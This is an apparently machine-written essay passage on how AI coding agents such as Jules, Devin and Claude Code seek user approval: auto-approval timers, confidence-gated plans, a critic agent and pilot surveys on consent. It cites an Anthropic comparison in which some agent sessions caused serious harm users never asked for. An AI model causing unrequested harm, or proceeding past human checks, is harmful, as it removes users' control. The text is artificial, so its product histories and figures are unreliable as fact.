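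When an action passes the automated check, the agent proceeds without checking in, although the user can still watch and interrupt. This should greatly reduce the user's burden, but its effect on residual error is less certain. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions where users approved actions manually, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those that used the automated check.

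Users chose between the two arrangements themselves, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the kind of work they did. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they could differ even if the rate of harm were identical, if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions of one kind than of the other. The result is still useful because it is a rare attempt to measure the harm that remained after real users had a chance to intervene, and it does not support the idea that a prompt for every action keeps people safer.

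### Plans that go ahead without an answer

Two coding agents have treated a user's silence as approval of a whole plan. One is Google's Jules, which writes a plan before it writes any code. The user can open each step, ask for changes in a chat and click to approve. According to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*, Jules will "eventually auto-approve the plan" if the user navigates away, so the user doesn't have to wait. The guide describes a timer but doesn't give its length, so a user can't tell how long they have to object.

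Users who want more involvement can ask for it at the start. In August 2025, Google's *Interactive Plan* introduced a mode in which Jules reads the code, asks clarifying questions and then works out the plan with the user. This mode combines questions about what the user wants with a chance to review the method, which, according to the theory section, is worthwhile when mistakes would be serious.

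In January 2026, Google added a second agent to its coding agent, Jules, for plans that no person has to approve. The second agent criticises and refines each plan before Jules starts on the code. *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports a 9.5 percent reduction in task failure rates and slightly slower planning, but it doesn't describe the method or give the original failure rate. If the reduction is relative and 30 percent of tasks failed before, about 27 percent would fail now. A second agent may well notice a missing step or a change to the wrong file, but it can't discover a wish that the user never expressed, so it replaces only part of what a human reviewer could contribute.

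Cognition has changed how its agent Devin handles plan approval. Cognition's *Devin December '24 Product Update* (2024) describes a setting called "Agency". When it was turned off, Devin waited for the user to approve its plan. In March 2025, Cognition (2025) introduced a version that waited 30 seconds by default and then went ahead. Users could stop the countdown by clicking "Wait for my approval", or change the default in the settings.

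Thirty seconds is long enough for a user to notice that Devin has picked the wrong part of a program, but hardly enough to open the files a plan refers to and check its reasoning. For a user who has stepped away from the screen, it is the same as no wait at all. The drone experiments found that short windows made people hurry, though those operators stayed at their screens.

The fixed wait was the announced default for less than two months. On 15 May 2025, Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025) made waiting depend on the agent's confidence, which Devin now reported as green, yellow or red. At green, Devin went ahead and accepted feedback while it worked. At yellow or red, it asked questions and waited for approval. Users could still tell it to wait every time.

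This is close to Horvitz's rule of asking when unsure and acting when confident, and it depends on how well the agent judges itself. Cognition reports that sessions rated green were twice as likely as those rated red to end in a merged pull request (a code change that the project accepted). The ratings are therefore informative, but this doesn't show that a green plan is safe to start without approval. If 30 percent of red sessions ended in a merged change, for example, 60 percent of green ones would, and the other 40 percent would have started without approval and ended without a merged change. The rule, as Cognition describes it, also doesn't account for the stakes, so a green plan to change a payment system goes ahead on the same terms as one to change the colour of a button.

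Cognition's help page *Interactive Planning* still gave the 30-second wait as the default in July 2026, more than a year after the company had announced the change. By November, Cognition had replaced the page with general advice on what to use Devin for.

As of December 2026, Devin's users make most of the decision before the work begins. Cognition's guide for new users describes an Ask mode, in which Devin can answer questions and draft a plan but can't change the code, and an Agent mode, in which it works on its own. The guide recommends starting in Ask mode unless the plan is already complete. When the plan is ready, the user approves it by clicking "Send to Devin". There is no timer, so Devin doesn't start until the user clicks. The guide describes no second wait for approval once Agent mode has started.

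According to Cognition's release notes (2026), the same choice has been available in a menu beside the message box since mid-November, with "Plan" as one of the Ask modes. Cognition describes a Plan mode in Devin's desktop version that can offer the user several options, writes the plan to a file and then asks whether to start. If the user writes "megaplan" in a message, the agent must ask at least one question before writing the plan. So one product now has questions, options and plan approval, and the user chooses how much of each to have.

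### A timer on questions

If an agent proceeds when the user doesn't reply within a time limit, the risk is greater after a question than after a proposed plan. The agent may be fairly confident in its plan, but it usually asks a question because it has found something it doesn't know. Claude Code nevertheless began in mid-2026 to continue on its own when users didn't answer its questions.

Thariq, the engineer who made the change, explained it in an online discussion that July. Users had complained that a question could hold up a long job without their noticing. Feedback inside Anthropic was good, so Anthropic released the timer to everyone, on by default and without listing it in the changelog. He apologised and said it should have been optional. He also wrote that he hadn't meant the question tool as a "safety gate", but some users had come to rely on it as one.

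The website nocode.tech reports that a complaint filed on 2 July drew 384 thumbs-up and 143 comments, and that Anthropic reversed the change about two days later. The new release made questions wait indefinitely again unless a user opts into a timer.

The replies to Thariq show why neither waiting for an answer nor continuing without one suits every user. One user wanted Claude to continue. They had left it on what they hoped would be an hours-long job and returned to find that it had asked a question near the start and waited. Another wanted Claude to stop for an answer, but it went on while they were still reading its message and hadn't reached the question.

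Electric Elves' five-minute limit had the same problem 26 years earlier, because an agent often can't tell whether its user is at lunch or reading. One person in the discussion dealt with this by telling Claude that they were going to make dinner and would be away for two hours, or by asking it to bring back results before any structural change. They said this worked fairly well with recent models. Such a message gives the agent permission in advance and specifies when that permission ends.

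A tool with a timer also needs to handle late answers. *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* is a bug report from a user of a June 2026 version of Cursor, another coding tool. It describes answers given through askTool, Cursor's question feature, that didn't reach the model because the time had run out. The user asked Cursor either to accept late answers or to make clear that it hadn't sent them. They also asked for a way to turn the timer off, since some people never want the agent to proceed on its own assumptions. Gulati and colleagues' results suggest that late answers are worth accepting in code repair, where a correction still helped near the end of the work.

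### What pilots said they preferred

The complaints about timers come from people annoyed enough to write, so we can't tell from them what most users want. Olson and Sarter studied preferences more systematically by surveying 206 airline pilots about management by consent, management by exception and full automation. This survey was separate from their experiment on missed conflicts.

The pilots strongly preferred consent, and the reason they gave most often was control. But they moved towards exception when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task wasn't critical.

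These exceptions match the cost formula fairly well. A busy pilot has less attention to spare, so each request for consent is more of a burden. If the task isn't critical, a mistake does little harm. The choice is harder when a critical action comes at a busy moment, because the pilot has good reasons both to keep control and to give it up. Olson and Sarter's experiment suggests that consent offers less protection at such moments than it seems to, because pilots missed more conflicts when time was short.

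About 78 percent of the pilots said that automation had surprised them. Many also said that it was too easy to override, too hard to override, or both. Agents can also respond too easily to user input. In the discussion with Thariq, several users complained that when they clicked on Claude Code's window just to bring it to the front, the program treated the click as a choice or an approval. Some of the approvals in the logs may therefore be accidental.

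The pilots' preferences may only partly apply to people who use agents. Pilots are responsible for their passengers' lives and have trained to take over from the automation, while someone who asks an agent to book a restaurant has much less reason to insist on control. The way the pilots' preference changed seems more likely to carry over than its starting point. For example, a person who wants to approve every payment may still be glad if the agent sorts their photos without asking.

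### What agents' users say and what they choose

Surveys of agents' users have so far covered supervision in general more than the four forms of check-in. Anthropic cites a 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, in which people who build and run agents described most agents in use as simple and supervised by humans. It also cites Sarkar (2025), who found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by an agent. This is consistent with the rise in auto-approval with experience, but experienced developers may accept more code because they write better requests, because they check less, or both.

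Users disagree about whether an agent should offer options or ask open questions. One person who replied to Thariq regularly tells Claude to use its menu of options because it is easier to work with than questions in plain text. Another called the menu the most annoying thing in the program and wanted to turn it off, because cancelling it to type a normal reply takes extra steps. A button annoyed one of Paludan and colleagues' clients in a similar way.

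Users protested when Claude Code stopped waiting for their answers, yet many users had already removed the prompts that gave them control over its actions. The two groups may overlap very little, which would explain the apparent conflict. A few hundred thumbs-up on the complaints can come from a small minority of users, and people who were happy with the change had no reason to report a bug.

But one person could sensibly skip permission prompts and still insist on answering the agent's questions. Most permission prompts concern routine commands, where a refusal would seldom improve anything. A question concerns something the agent has failed to work out, and the user's answer may change the whole job. In the cost formula, the chance of error is low for the prompts and high for the questions. Such a user keeps their attention for the check-ins where it is most useful, much as the pilots gave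 up consent first for tasks that weren't critical.

Programmers can also more easily do without approval prompts because they can run tests, compare the new code with the old and restore an earlier version. Anthropic expects users to move from approving actions to watching the agent more slowly, or in a different way, where checking the result takes as much expertise as producing it. For example, a user can't run a test to see whether an agent's letter to a landlord will cause offence. Some people who build software can't judge the results either. One commenter in the July discussion described working with designers and product managers who switched between plan mode and automatic mode without knowing whether they were breaking anything.

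Defaults make all these choices harder to interpret. At the time of Anthropic's study, newer users of Claude Code kept at least some manual approval in roughly 80 percent of their sessions, partly because that was the default. Since August 2026, the automated check has been the default on several subscription plans, and many new users will probably keep it for the same reason. Anthropic could learn more about what people prefer by randomly assigning new users different defaults and recording how many switch. If it also had reviewers check a sample of the plans users approved, it could estimate how many errors each group let through.
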